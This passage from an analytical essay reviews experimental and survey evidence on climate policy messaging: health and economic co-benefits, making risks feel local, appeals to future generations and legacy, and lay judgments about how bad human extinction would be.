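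The result is also weaker evidence for co-benefits than it appears, because most of the questions were about air pollution. Better health is the main reason to reduce air pollution, and it is a co-benefit only when a measure has another aim, such as limiting climate change. A conservative who wants cleaner air might be satisfied with filters on power station chimneys, which catch soot but not carbon dioxide. The health sentence also persuaded conservatives only after the researchers had removed the reference to fossil fuels. A minister proposing a fuel tax can't avoid mentioning fuel for long, and her opponents will certainly bring it up.

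### Benefits for people who doubt climate change

In 2012, an experiment by Paul Bain and co-authors compared messages about the risks of climate change with messages saying that action on climate change would advance technology or create a more considerate society. According to Walker, Kurz and Russel (2018), in *Towards an understanding of when non-climate frames can generate public support*, the messages about these wider benefits led to more engagement, particularly among climate sceptics. The outcome included intentions to practise "environmental citizenship", roughly a readiness to become active on the issue as a citizen.

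This result is weak evidence for appeals to self-interest, though it is often cited in favour of co-benefits. A more considerate society benefits everyone who lives in it, and few people would see it as a personal reward for supporting a fuel tax. If the messages worked, it may have been because sceptics also care about what kind of country they live in.

A large cross-national study by Bain and others, published in 2016, found that belief in certain co-benefits was as strongly related to people's motivation to act as belief in climate change. This is a correlation, so, as in the 20-country survey, people's support for action may have come before their beliefs about co-benefits. The 2012 experiment is better evidence that messages can change people's intentions.

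### Bernauer and McGrath's null result

In 2016 Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reported that they could not reproduce this effect. Their study, *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, took much of its wording for climate risk, economic co-benefits and community building from Bain's experiment, and it also measured environmental citizenship. They added a text about health and measured two more outcomes, support for government climate policy and intentions to change one's own behaviour. Each outcome combined the answers to several questions. The two experiments had 1,664 American participants in total according to the accepted manuscript and 1,675 according to the published version.

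The average effects were very weak and statistically insignificant, with no consistent pattern across the texts and outcomes. This was also true in the parts of the study that most closely resembled Bain's.

Bernauer and McGrath found no sign of the special appeal to sceptics that Bain had reported. They divided participants by their scepticism about climate change, their awareness of it and their party, and the effects did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the larger estimates came from people in the first experiment who did not think climate change was serious. These estimates pointed towards lower support for climate policy, but they were not statistically significant, so they don't show that co-benefits put sceptics off.

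A study of this size could have missed a modest effect. The two experiments together had an average of about 400 people for each of the four texts. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, the difference between two groups of 400 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 4 points could easily go undetected. This calculation is only a rough guide, because scales made from several questions are more sensitive. Bernauer and McGrath also suspect that the published literature leans toward finding effects, because researchers often fail to publish null results.

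They advise policymakers to keep the reduction of climate risk as the main argument, because time, money, political capital and public attention are limited, and promoting other benefits could divert them from an argument in which scientists and governments have already invested heavily. This is sensible advice for a government with a long-running campaign, but the experiments found little difference in how well the arguments persuade, so an organisation starting from nothing would have no reason to prefer either. And if messages fail because people have heard the arguments before, that should apply at least as much to climate risk, which was the conventional argument.

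Bernauer and McGrath also call for more realistic experiments, which would combine messages, add pictures, or include opponents' replies, and would account for people choosing what they read.

### Whether readers believe in the benefit

A co-benefit can only help if people believe the measure will deliver it. In a British experiment that Matthew Lockwood published in 2011, a message about energy security won more support for renewable energy than messages about climate change or economic growth. But no message, whether about energy security, the climate or comfort, affected support for compulsory energy efficiency in homes. Walker and colleagues suggest that people may have found it easy to see how wind and solar power would make the energy supply more secure, and harder to see how they would produce growth. They tested this idea in the second of their three small studies in England.

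In the first, 240 students at the University of Exeter read what looked like an online news article about strict measures to reduce car use, such as congestion charges and higher fuel prices. One version justified the measures on public health grounds and another on climate change grounds. Two others gave both reasons in the same words but in opposite orders. Students were more supportive when health was the only reason or came first. The difference was small, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Sceptics did not respond more strongly to the health argument than other students.

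The effect of order suggests that a campaign can emphasize health without hiding the climate. The usual explanation is that people base their judgment on the first reason they meet and treat the next as an extra. A minister could therefore put asthma in the headline and carbon dioxide in the second paragraph. However, the study used one sample of students at one university and tested the health message only against a climate message.

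The second study asked 59 students about a lower national speed limit and a higher fuel price. The health argument was that the speed limit would reduce traffic accidents and the fuel price would reduce obesity. Students found the argument about accidents much more believable. As the researchers had predicted, the health version of the article did better relative to the climate version for the speed limit than for the fuel price. On a seven-point scale, average support for the speed limit was 4.51 with the health argument and 3.81 with the climate argument. Average support for the fuel price was 3.26 with the health argument and 3.58 with the climate argument. Neither difference was significant on its own, so the study gives more support to the general idea that health arguments work better when they are believable than to any particular message.

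The third study is the closest to a pure appeal to self-interest. Researchers showed 80 people in a London park a government plan to double renewable energy, presented as a way to tackle either climate change or rising energy prices. In a British survey at the time, nearly 60 percent of people were worried about their energy bills. Yet support was 0.42 points lower with the price argument, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants were less convinced that renewables would help with prices than with climate change, and this doubt statistically accounted for much of the gap in support.

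More importantly, the article about prices did not make readers expect any more personal benefit from the policy, so k in the model did not change. Although people who did expect to benefit were more supportive, the study provides little evidence about how people respond to a personal gain they believe in. It does show that mentioning a household worry, such as energy bills, isn't enough to convince people that a policy will relieve it.

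### Farmers and economic gains

The best recent evidence for messages about economic co-benefits comes from American agriculture, where most producers are sceptical that humans cause climate change. *The appeal of climate program framing depends on climate beliefs* (Hunt and Hillis, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in which 853 producers judged public climate programmes. Programmes that stressed co-benefits received more support overall, and economic co-benefits had a stronger effect than social or environmental ones.

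Hunt and Hillis then used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, to compare producers with different views of climate change. Co-benefits did not work for the most sceptical group. The most concerned group responded strongly to direct climate benefits but not to co-benefits. The overall gain must therefore have come mainly from producers between these extremes.

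This result may differ from Bernauer and McGrath's because their participants read different arguments for climate policy in general, whereas the producers judged programmes aimed at their own industry. A farmer may see an economic co-benefit as a feature of the programme, like a subsidy or a guaranteed price. She can prefer a programme that promises to make her farm more profitable without having changed her views. Farmers also know a good deal about what makes farms profitable, so they may find such a promise easier to judge than the claim that wind farms will lower their bills.

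### The claim that health messages double support

In 2023 Wellcome, a British health research foundation, published a review of research on climate and health communication. The press release included a call for more studies, especially in the Global South (Wellcome, 2023). A large study appeared in the spring of 2026, and headlines such as Outlook Business' *Linking Climate to Health Doubles Public Support, Says Report* made its result sound spectacular.

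*Climate-Health Messages Build Support for Climate Action* is a report by the Climate Opinion Research Exchange (CORE), funded by Wellcome. According to ThePrint's *Health vs. Heat* (2026), CORE surveyed over 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa and tested 16 messages against a control group that received none. Twelve messages were about health, including heat, air pollution and mental health. The other four were about nature, future generations, jobs and the economy, and the cost of living.

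The media release in Carbon News' *Health-framed messages are twice as effective at shifting people's attitudes* (2026) claims that information about health shifted attitudes "twice as often" as other information about climate risks. Public support itself did not double, and was already too high to do so. In South Africa, 85 percent of respondents wanted the government to do more about climate change, and in India, the lowest of the four countries, 66 percent did.

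Two articles on the recruitment site AcademicJobs explain this as the number of attitudes that each message shifted by a statistically significant amount. They are Harlow's *Health-Focused Climate Messages Double Public Support in India* and *The Transformative Power of Climate-Health Messaging in South Africa*.

| Average number of attitudes shifted | Health messages | Other messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
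| Four countries, according to the article on India | 10 | 5.25 | 1.9 |
| Four countries, according to the article on South Africa | 5.25 | 2.63 | 2.0 |
| India | 4 | 3.25 | 1.2 |
| South Africa | 6.9 | 3.75 | 1.8 |

The articles contradict each other on the overall counts, so the exact figures are unreliable. But both give a ratio of about two and describe it as a ratio of counts. If the country figures are right, the advantage in India was small.

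Counting significant results is a poor way to measure persuasion. Suppose a shift must reach 6 percentage points to be significant. A health message that moves ten attitudes by 7 points each would score ten, and a jobs message that moves the same attitudes by 5 points each would score zero, although their effects on each attitude differ by only 2 points.

The reported effects are moderate. In India, messages about air pollution and access to healthcare raised demand for urgent action by 7 to 8 points. The winner's curse has probably inflated these effects, because they were the strongest of 16 messages and each group had only about 400 people. In South Africa, a message about mothers' health raised the average number of policies that people supported from 9.45 to 9.74 out of 12.

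The survey also provides little evidence about co-benefits, because its health messages described the damage that climate change does to health. It presented air pollution as something that climate change makes worse. The message about jobs also seems to have been about harm, since, according to the report, learning about the climate crisis's "impact on job security" can deepen concern in India. The survey therefore mostly compared messages about different kinds of climate damage. Averaging the four other messages also hides differences between them. In India, for example, the message about jobs and the economy did as well as the one about access to healthcare.

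A study publicised by the Rockefeller Foundation comes closer to comparing harms with economic co-benefits. Messages about the consequences of climate change were about twice as effective as messages about "jobs and innovation" at raising support for climate action and clean energy. Support rose by 10 points among people on the political right, from 61 to 71 percent, and by 4 points on the left. If conservatives respond this well to messages that address climate change directly, campaigners have less reason to avoid the subject with them. But "twice as effective" could mean 10 points against 5 or 2 against 1, and a campaign would budget very differently in each case. Messages about clean energy did best when they stressed energy independence and protection from volatile world markets, which are also co-benefits, so the study isn't evidence against co-benefit messages in general.

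### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. The experiment by Myers and others measured hope and anger, Petrovic and colleagues asked mainly about air pollution, and Bernauer and McGrath asked about climate policy. Someone can feel more hopeful about climate change and want cleaner air without becoming more willing to pay a carbon tax. Results also varied by outcome within the third experiment by Petrovic and colleagues, where the health sentence helped with conservatives on government policy but did worse than the climate sentence on personal responsibility.

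The results also depend on what each message was compared with. CORE compared its messages with no message, while Bernauer and McGrath compared arguments with each other. Two equally persuasive messages would therefore both appear effective in CORE's study but show no difference in Bernauer and McGrath's.

Differences between audiences explain more, and several studies agree on them. People already concerned about climate change responded best to the climate or environmental argument in the experiment on hope and in the conjoint with farmers, as did liberals in the work on air pollution. Replacing that argument with a co-benefit may therefore weaken support among a measure's most reliable supporters. The most sceptical farmers did not respond to co-benefits, and the most conservative Americans on Mechanical Turk rejected both health and climate as reasons to burn less fossil fuel. Bain's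 experiment is the main evidence that co-benefits are especially persuasive to sceptics, but neither Bernauer and McGrath nor Walker and colleagues found the same pattern. People with moderate doubts seem a more promising audience than committed opponents.

Messages also differ in how much new information they give people. Dustin Gilbreath, CORE's lead researcher, suggests this is one reason health messages did well. Campaigners have used arguments about jobs and the cost of living "over and over again", he told Changemakr Asia's *Climate Health Risks Drive Stronger Public Support for Government Action*, while health is probably newer to some audiences. This explanation fits Bernauer and McGrath's account of their null result and the success of the five-minute video that explained how a carbon tax works. If it is right, the advantage of health messages should shrink as more campaigns adopt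 them. Researchers could test it by asking people what they know about a policy's co-benefits some weeks before showing them a message. Parents who learn from the message that soot from a nearby power station reaches their children's school should then change their minds more often than parents who already knew.

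## Messages that make the risk feel closer

A campaign can also appeal to people's self-interest without promising a side benefit, by presenting the danger itself as something that could affect them personally. Instead of talking about exhaust fumes, the minister could show drivers a map of their own town under water and defend the fuel tax as a way to protect their houses.

In the model of the listener, this message should raise s, the value of the reduced risk to the listener herself. She would accept the tax only if s rose from 10 to above 30. Like a speech about people in 2100, the message's effect depends on how likely she thinks the tax is to work. If she gave it only a 10% chance, s would have to rise above 510.

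### Construal-level theory

Psychological distance is how far off something feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. A flood feels closer if it comes next winter rather than in 2080, if it hits the next street rather than Bangladesh, if it hits people like oneself, or if it is certain to happen.

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal-level theory to explain how this distance affects thinking. According to the theory, people directly experience only the here and now and have to imagine everything else, and the further away something is, the more abstractly they imagine it. *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* (Brügger, Dessai and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a heatwave. A passenger on a crowded bus notices the stale air and the sweat running down her body, but she has no such details when she imagines a heatwave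 decades away.

Distance also changes what people consider when they decide. Brügger and colleagues describe research in which people who expected a policy to start soon paid attention to concrete circumstances, such as what others thought of it, while those who expected it to start much later relied more on their values. Similarly, convenience better predicted what people intended to do in the near future, and values better predicted their more distant plans.

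The theory therefore predicts that people will judge a danger on different grounds when it is near, not that they will do more about it. Even its central claim may not hold for climate change. For *Climate Change From a Distance*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) ran two surveys and an experiment in Australia. They measured abstract thinking partly by asking people whether "growing a garden" meant planting seeds (concrete) or getting fresh vegetables (abstract). In all three studies, abstract thinking was unrelated to how distant climate change felt.

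### From nearness to concern to support

The usual argument for messages about local harm has several steps, each of which could fail. It assumes that people do too little about climate change because the problem feels distant. A message about local harm should then make the problem feel closer, which should make people more concerned and so more willing to support costly measures.

Most people may not see climate change as distant. In a review of the research, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) found that most people in opinion polls say climate change is happening now and close by. But Americans have continued to think it is more likely to harm other people than themselves, according to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, even though communities across the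 country have already felt its effects. Messages can therefore probably still make the danger feel somewhat more personal.

Making a risk feel closer is surprisingly hard. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *'Going the distance'?*, note that experiments often fail to reduce perceived distance substantially. In one British experiment, a text that mentioned the United Kingdom more than 20 times made climate change feel only slightly closer than a text about the whole world did, and the difference could have been due to chance. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, found inconsistent effects when they tried to make climate change feel closer socially and in time.

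The link between nearness and concern has more support, though much of it is correlational. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom for *The psychological distance of climate change* (2012). People who felt closer to the problem were generally more concerned (University of Nottingham, *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, 2012). But concern could also make the problem feel closer, since someone who worries about floods will notice more of them nearby.

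More concern doesn't necessarily produce more support. In the 20-country survey, the video about impacts in the viewer's own country raised worry but did little to increase support for policies. *Why Climate Change Rhetoric Simultaneously Succeeds and Fails*, a contributor's post on HuffPost, reports that messages about personal relevance increased concern but reduced people's willingness to advocate on the issue. HuffPost did not edit its contributors' posts, so this is weaker evidence than the survey.

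### Experiments on local and distant impacts

Researchers can test directly whether descriptions of nearby harm increase support. Spence and Pidgeon (2010), in *Framing and Communicating Climate Change*, tested this with 161 psychology students who lived in or near Cardiff. The students read about 900 words on the effects of climate change in either Britain or continental Europe. They then saw photographs of floods and a map of Cardiff or Rome after a sea-level rise of 5 or 10 metres. The researchers chose Rome partly because its coastline would produce a similar-looking map.

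*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) reports two experiments in the United Kingdom. In the first, 80 psychology students read a short text about climate change in either the UK or the world as a whole. In the second, 330 participants with an average age of 32 read either a text that mentioned the UK more than 20 times or a matching global version.

| Experiment | Outcome | Near version | Distant version |
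|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and Pidgeon | Attitude to limiting climate change | 3.78 | 3.60 |
| Brügger and colleagues, first | Support for 11 climate policies | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Brügger and colleagues, second | Support for 11 climate policies | 3.37 | 3.36 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The Cardiff experiment had a margin of error of almost 0.3 points, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The second experiment by Brügger and colleagues was more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.16 points (a fifth of a standard deviation), so any benefit it missed was probably small. The near text made people rate the risks to themselves and their area slightly higher (3.49 against 3.31), but it did not significantly increase their support for policies or their own plans to reduce emissions.

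These texts might have failed because they hardly changed how close climate change felt. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018), in *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?*, largely rule out that explanation for their own result. They gave Americans a visual task that made the Maldives, an island nation threatened by rising seas, seem either relatively near or far away. The harm was the same in both versions. People in the near group judged the islands to be closer and described the effects of climate change there in more concrete language, as construal-level theory predicts, but they were no more supportive of climate policy. However, the Maldives remain a foreign country however near they seem, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond to messages about floods in their own street.

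A 2013 study by Leila Scannell and Robert Gifford seems to favour local messages. According to Brügger and colleagues, it found that people became more engaged with climate change after seeing a poster about local harm than after seeing no poster, while a poster about global sea-level rise had no such effect. But the study didn't directly compare the local and global posters. Some of the local posters were also about forest fires or beetle infestations, which may have been more striking than rising seas regardless of distance.

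In *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, Heinz, Koessler and Engel (2023) cite other experiments which found that near impacts increase concern or stated willingness to act. The results are more discouraging for policy support, which a minister proposing a fuel tax would need. Schoenefeld and McCauley (2015), for example, found the same level of support for climate policies whether people had read local information, global information or none.

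### Who suffers and where

Many experiments change several kinds of distance at once. For a British reader, floods in Bangladesh are farther away than floods in Britain, and they also affect people she may see as less like herself. The working paper *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* (2025) separates the four kinds of distance with a conjoint experiment in which 700 Republicans responded to descriptions of natural disasters.

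Social distance mattered most. Disasters that affected the respondents' own social group raised favourable attitudes on climate change by 2 to 5 percentage points. More severe disasters also raised these attitudes, but place, time and likelihood generally had no significant effect. The sample included no Democrats or independents, so the result may not apply to Americans in general.

It also isn't clear that self-interest explains this effect. A Republican in Ohio who reads about flooded Republicans in Florida is in no more danger than before. In the model, the description would raise a, the weight she gives to other living people, and not s. A small change would be enough because so much is at stake for others. The listener would accept the measure if a rose from 0.02 to just above 0.03.

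Heinz and colleagues reached a different conclusion in Germany, where 383 people read an interview with a flood victim. The text was the same in each version, but the victim could be Paul Weber in Germany or Samudra Sudarshan in India. People who read about the Indian victim were less willing to sign a petition for climate protection, the least demanding of the three responses measured. The researchers attribute this to where he lived, not to his background. Donations and approval of climate policies did not differ. The two studies used different audiences and different signs of social closeness, so it is hard to say which dimension matters most in general.

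### Why nearness can fail

Local harm can look small because people in rich countries with mild climates often expect the worst damage elsewhere, and some Britons have looked forward to better weather. A message about Cardiff may therefore draw attention to what they see as the less serious part of the problem. Spence and Pidgeon found that students who read about distant impacts rated the effects of climate change as more severe than those who read about local impacts (4.04 against 3.81), even though both groups' maps showed the same rise in sea level.

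But the students who read about Cardiff also found the information more personally relevant. These two effects may have cancelled out, which would explain why attitudes to limiting climate change hardly differed. Heinz and colleagues suggest that opposing effects could also explain other null results. This explanation is plausible, but the Cardiff experiment did not test whether lower perceived severity reduced support. People also do not always see local problems as milder. In a Chinese study, participants judged water pollution to be more severe in their own area than on a distant fictional island.

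People may also respond to a nearby danger by protecting themselves instead of helping to prevent it. A homeowner who fears wildfire can clear her gutters this weekend and get the full benefit, while a carbon tax in her country will barely change the number of fires. In a trial published in December 2025, Nurit Nobel and Michael Hiscox emailed advice on protecting their homes to nearly 13,000 homeowners in fire-prone parts of Australia, according to Nautilus. Emails that named the homeowner's suburb were nearly twice as effective as those that named no place.

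Making a risk feel closer can evidently lead people to protect themselves when they have something useful to do. The trial doesn't show that self-protection replaces support for prevention, because the emails were about gutters and trees, not emissions. Brügger and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Evans, Milfont and Lawrence in which considering local adaptation made people more willing to cut emissions. There is therefore little evidence that frightened homeowners lose interest in climate policy.

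In their 2015 article, Brügger and colleagues argue that people who feel threatened but powerless may protect themselves in purely psychological ways, by avoiding the subject, doubting the science or deciding that governments and large companies should solve the problem. There is evidence that people react to threatening climate information in these ways, but much less evidence that nearness makes such reactions more common. In the larger of the 2016 experiments, the near text did not make people more afraid, or less confident that climate measures work or that they could act themselves. However, a text about people's own street might frighten them more than one about the UK.

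The 2015 article adds that people differ in which places they care about. Someone who has lived in one town all her life may respond strongly to a threat to it, while someone who thinks of herself as a citizen of the world may care as much about Rome as about her own town. This is a reasonable inference from research on attachment to places and could explain why average effects are so small. Testing it would require an experiment that measured people's attachments before showing them the message.

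Finally, people may rely more on their moral principles when they think about distant consequences than when they think about near ones. If so, someone who cares about strangers might support a fuel tax more readily when she thinks about the world in 2100 than when she thinks about her own town next year. Thinking about next year could also remind her of what the tax will cost her then, so a near message might raise c along with s.

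The evidence that moral principles lead people to act on distant risks is at best suggestive. In the 2012 British survey, people who thought climate change would mainly affect developing countries were more prepared to act, which fits a moral motive but doesn't prove one. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the version that made climate change seem further off in time was unexpectedly associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that moral principles were the reason.

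The first experiment by Brügger and colleagues tested the mechanism more closely, using scepticism about climate change instead of moral values. Among students who had read about the whole world, sceptics saw less risk and were less supportive of measures to adapt to climate change. Among those who had read about the UK, scepticism made little difference to either. If abstract beliefs do matter more when a risk seems distant, a speech about 2100 could strengthen support among people who already care about future generations and weaken it among people who doubt that the climate is changing.

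## Messages about future generations and human survival

A minister who defends a fuel tax by talking about 2100 could be asking drivers to protect their grandchildren, to do right by people they will never meet, or to help humanity survive. Campaigners often combine these appeals, even though the appeals rely on different motives. Someone with no children, for example, may still feel a duty to strangers in the next century.

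The model of the listener is simplified in that it gives all future people the same weight, b, whereas most people would weight a grandchild far more heavily than a stranger. An appeal to family therefore relies on the large weight the listener already gives a few people, while an appeal on behalf of unknown generations has to increase the tiny weight she gives to billions.

### Letters from a future child

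Parents make large sacrifices for their children, but it is less clear whether a climate message can draw on that loyalty. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Fornwagner and Hauser in which parents invested substantially more in voluntary climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. The parents may have acted out of family loyalty, or they may have wanted to look good in front of their child.

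Powdthavee and colleagues tested a message instead. American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under read about two versions of 2050, one after limited climate action and one after strong action. Some read a factual report, some a letter from a stranger living in 2050, and some a letter from their own child in 2050. For the child's letter, parents supplied the child's name, age, gender and location, and an AI model worked these into the text. The table compares the effects of the letters with those of the factual report.

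| Outcome | Stranger's letter | Own child's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 | +0.63 points | +0.54 points |
| Support for a package of climate policies (1 to 7) | −0.01 points | −0.05 points |
| Share who gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity | +3 percentage points | +4 percentage points |

Only the effects on empathy were statistically significant. Neither letter detectably changed support for any of the package's eight parts, which included heavy taxes on coal and oil and a rise in income tax. The result for policy support is fairly precise, since the margin of error leaves room for a gain of less than 0.2 points. The donation result is less precise and is compatible with a gain of 9 or 10 percentage points.

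Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the researchers analysed only the 1,654 who had opened both versions of the future. They had planned this in advance, but the final sample contained 659 readers of the report and only 480 of the child's letter, so more people seem to have given up on the letters. Those who kept reading were probably more interested than average, which should have made the letters look better than they were.

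Parents' support for the policies was about half a point higher for each additional point of empathy for people in 2050. If empathy caused that difference, the letters should have raised support by about 0.3 points. Pessimism may have cancelled this gain. Parents who read a letter thought the better future was less likely than parents who read the report did, perhaps because the letters contrasted the two futures so starkly. This resembles a fall in p, although parents were asked whether the better future would happen, not whether the policies would work. The correlation may also overstate empathy's effect, since people who already favour climate policy may find it easier to empathise with people in 2050.

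The factual report also described life in 2050, so the experiment shows only that a personal letter adds little to the facts. The facts themselves may still have affected parents.

### The wish to leave a legacy

The legacy motive is the wish to be remembered well or to leave something good behind. It lies between self-interest and concern for others, because people gain a good name by helping those who come later. Ezra Markowitz and Lisa Zaval have argued that campaigners should get people to think about their legacy instead of themselves or their children, according to Grist.

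The main evidence in *How Will I Be Remembered?* (Zaval, Markowitz and Weber, 2015) is an experiment with 312 Americans from Mechanical Turk. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, which took six and a half minutes on average. The others wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a possible $10 prize to give to an environmental charity.

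| Outcome | No essay | Legacy essay |
|---|---|---|
| Climate beliefs (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 |
| Intentions to act (1 to 6) | 2.73 | 3.05 |
| Average donation | $2.31 | $3.34 |
| Share who donated | 61% | 70% |

The differences in beliefs, intentions and average donation were all significant. Donors also gave more, averaging about $4.80 after the essay and $3.80 without it. These effects are large for a framing experiment, especially one in which participants weren't asked to write about the climate.

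The cause of these effects is less clear. The control group wrote no essay, so the effects could come from spending several minutes thinking about one's own good qualities rather than about legacy in particular. The instructions also told people to think about how they would benefit future generations, which could increase concern for those generations even in someone who doesn't mind being forgotten. The essay did strengthen legacy motives on a separate scale, and this increase statistically accounted for part of the effect on intentions. The evidence that legacy motives were responsible for the effect on donations was inconclusive. A better control group would write an essay of the same length on a topic such as what their friends like about them.

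The experiment also asked only about intentions to change personal habits, such as buying green products, and not about support for a tax or a law. In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that thoughts of legacy change behaviour only when people feel some personal control over the outcome. This could be a problem for policy campaigns. Someone who casts one of millions of votes for a fuel tax has little control over the result and, unlike someone who plants a wood, has nothing of her own to show her grandchildren. The legacy motive may be more useful for recruiting donors, volunteers and ministers than for winning over voters.

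Zaval and colleagues drew partly on a 2010 study by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and her co-authors, which found that people cared more about their legacy when they thought about global warming in terms of burdens left to future generations rather than benefits. The legacy motive could also explain why thoughts of death might make people more generous to later generations, because a reminder of death may increase their desire to leave something that outlasts them. The essay task came close to such a reminder, since people usually picture being remembered after they have died, but the experiment can't show whether thoughts of death affected the results.

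### Responsibility to people not yet born

An appeal on behalf of unknown generations depends on people feeling responsible for strangers who can never thank them, rather than on family loyalty or the desire for a good reputation. Many people say they feel this responsibility, and in 2021 Stylianos Syropoulos and Ezra Markowitz reported that it was robustly related to concern for the environment. In later work cited by Powdthavee and colleagues, Syropoulos and co-authors found that writing a letter to one's future child increased donations, though that exercise also draws on family loyalty.

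Watkins and Goodwin found in 2020 that reflection exercises increased people's sense of moral obligation to future generations and, in some cases, their willingness to make sacrifices for the environment. The effect on environmental attitudes was less clear. Someone can sincerely conclude that she owes more to people in 2100 without seeing a fuel tax as the way to meet that obligation.

In the experiment with parents, concern for future people predicted stated support for climate policy much better than it predicted donations. Empathy with people in 2050, together with four measures of how distant and vivid the future seemed, explained 25 percent of the variation in support for the policy package but only 3 percent of the variation in donations. The comparison is rough and slightly unfair, because a yes-or-no choice about 50 cents is harder to predict than a rating, and some people who support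 climate policy may see no point in paying for trees.

### How bad extinction seems

Some appeals to humanity's future rest on a philosophical argument about extinction. If civilisation survives, it could last a very long time and include far more people than are alive now. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so on this view it would be much worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone but let the survivors rebuild.

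Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit into a survey. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everybody dying.

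In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent causes 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction would add another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths will therefore judge the gap between no catastrophe and near-extinction to be four times as great as the gap between near-extinction and extinction. To judge the second gap greater, she has to think that losing humanity's future is at least as bad as 4.8 billion further deaths. Schubert and colleagues describe people who make this judgment as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

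Few did. The researchers also gave altered versions of the question to other randomly chosen participants, in samples of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The percentages below include only participants who gave the expected ranking.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
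| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a long and extremely happy future | 77% | 67% |

Every version raised the share significantly except the sterility version in the United States, which narrowly missed significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims and neglect what comes afterwards. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, people are less absorbed by the immediate suffering and notice the end of the species more. The happy-future version had the largest effect, but participants who read it were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the prospect of happiness may not explain the whole effect.

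Neglect of the long term can't fully explain these judgments, because half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad even after a direct reminder about it. Some may have considered the future and decided that people who will never exist lose nothing. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, participants were close to neutral on whether an additional happy person makes the world better, and those who thought so were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad. Participants in this survey also expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction was.

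The researchers put the same question to people who regard reducing existential risk as the world's most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the original version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Campaigners from this group could easily misjudge their audience by giving a speech about the trillions of people who might never live. That seems to them the main loss, but four out of five listeners are thinking about the deaths of people alive now.

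Survival can still be a good subject for a speech. In the preliminary survey, 78 percent thought extinction would be bad, and people felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it. In the model, preventing extinction has value through s, because it saves the listener's life, and through o, because it saves everyone else's. A speech can appeal to both without asking the listener to value the distant future. To raise b, a campaigner would probably do better to describe a future worth having than to mention how long it could last, but the study tested moral judgements, not support for any measure.

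### Whether higher stakes change priorities

Support for reducing extinction risk looks weaker when people compare it with other issues. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63 percent of 185 Americans who were asked about the issue on its own agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

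People disagreed about extinction more than its average rank suggests. The ranks they gave it varied more than random ranking would produce, so many people must have placed it near the top or near the bottom. Survival probably does come first for a substantial minority, and an appeal that suits them may not persuade most others.

The median American in both surveys put the chance of extinction within the next hundred years at 5 percent, close to some expert estimates, so disbelief in the danger doesn't explain the low average. Nearly everyone in the first survey thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk, but the median respondent there thought the chance of extinction would have to reach 30 percent before prevention became the top priority.

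Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing this. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, to make them notice how much worse human extinction would be. This lowered the median probability at which they thought extinction should become the top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But it did not significantly change how they divided limited resources between extinction risks and issues such as healthcare and education.

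In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a short course on expected value, which means multiplying the size of a possible loss by its probability. The course explained why unlikely disasters can deserve priority if they are large enough. Most participants could do the calculations afterwards, but their priorities were the same as those of people who had not taken the course. The course also lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent.

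The researchers' own data give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On the same scale from −3 to +3, the control group leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the city experiment (0.54) and slightly towards current issues in the course experiment (−0.68). The two groups had answered different questions beforehand, and the city group had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. Priorities may therefore depend on what people have been thinking about, even if arguments about the size of the stakes do little to change them. People might also accept a particular measure against extinction without making the issue their top priority, but neither experiment tested that.

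### Potential Energy's message tests

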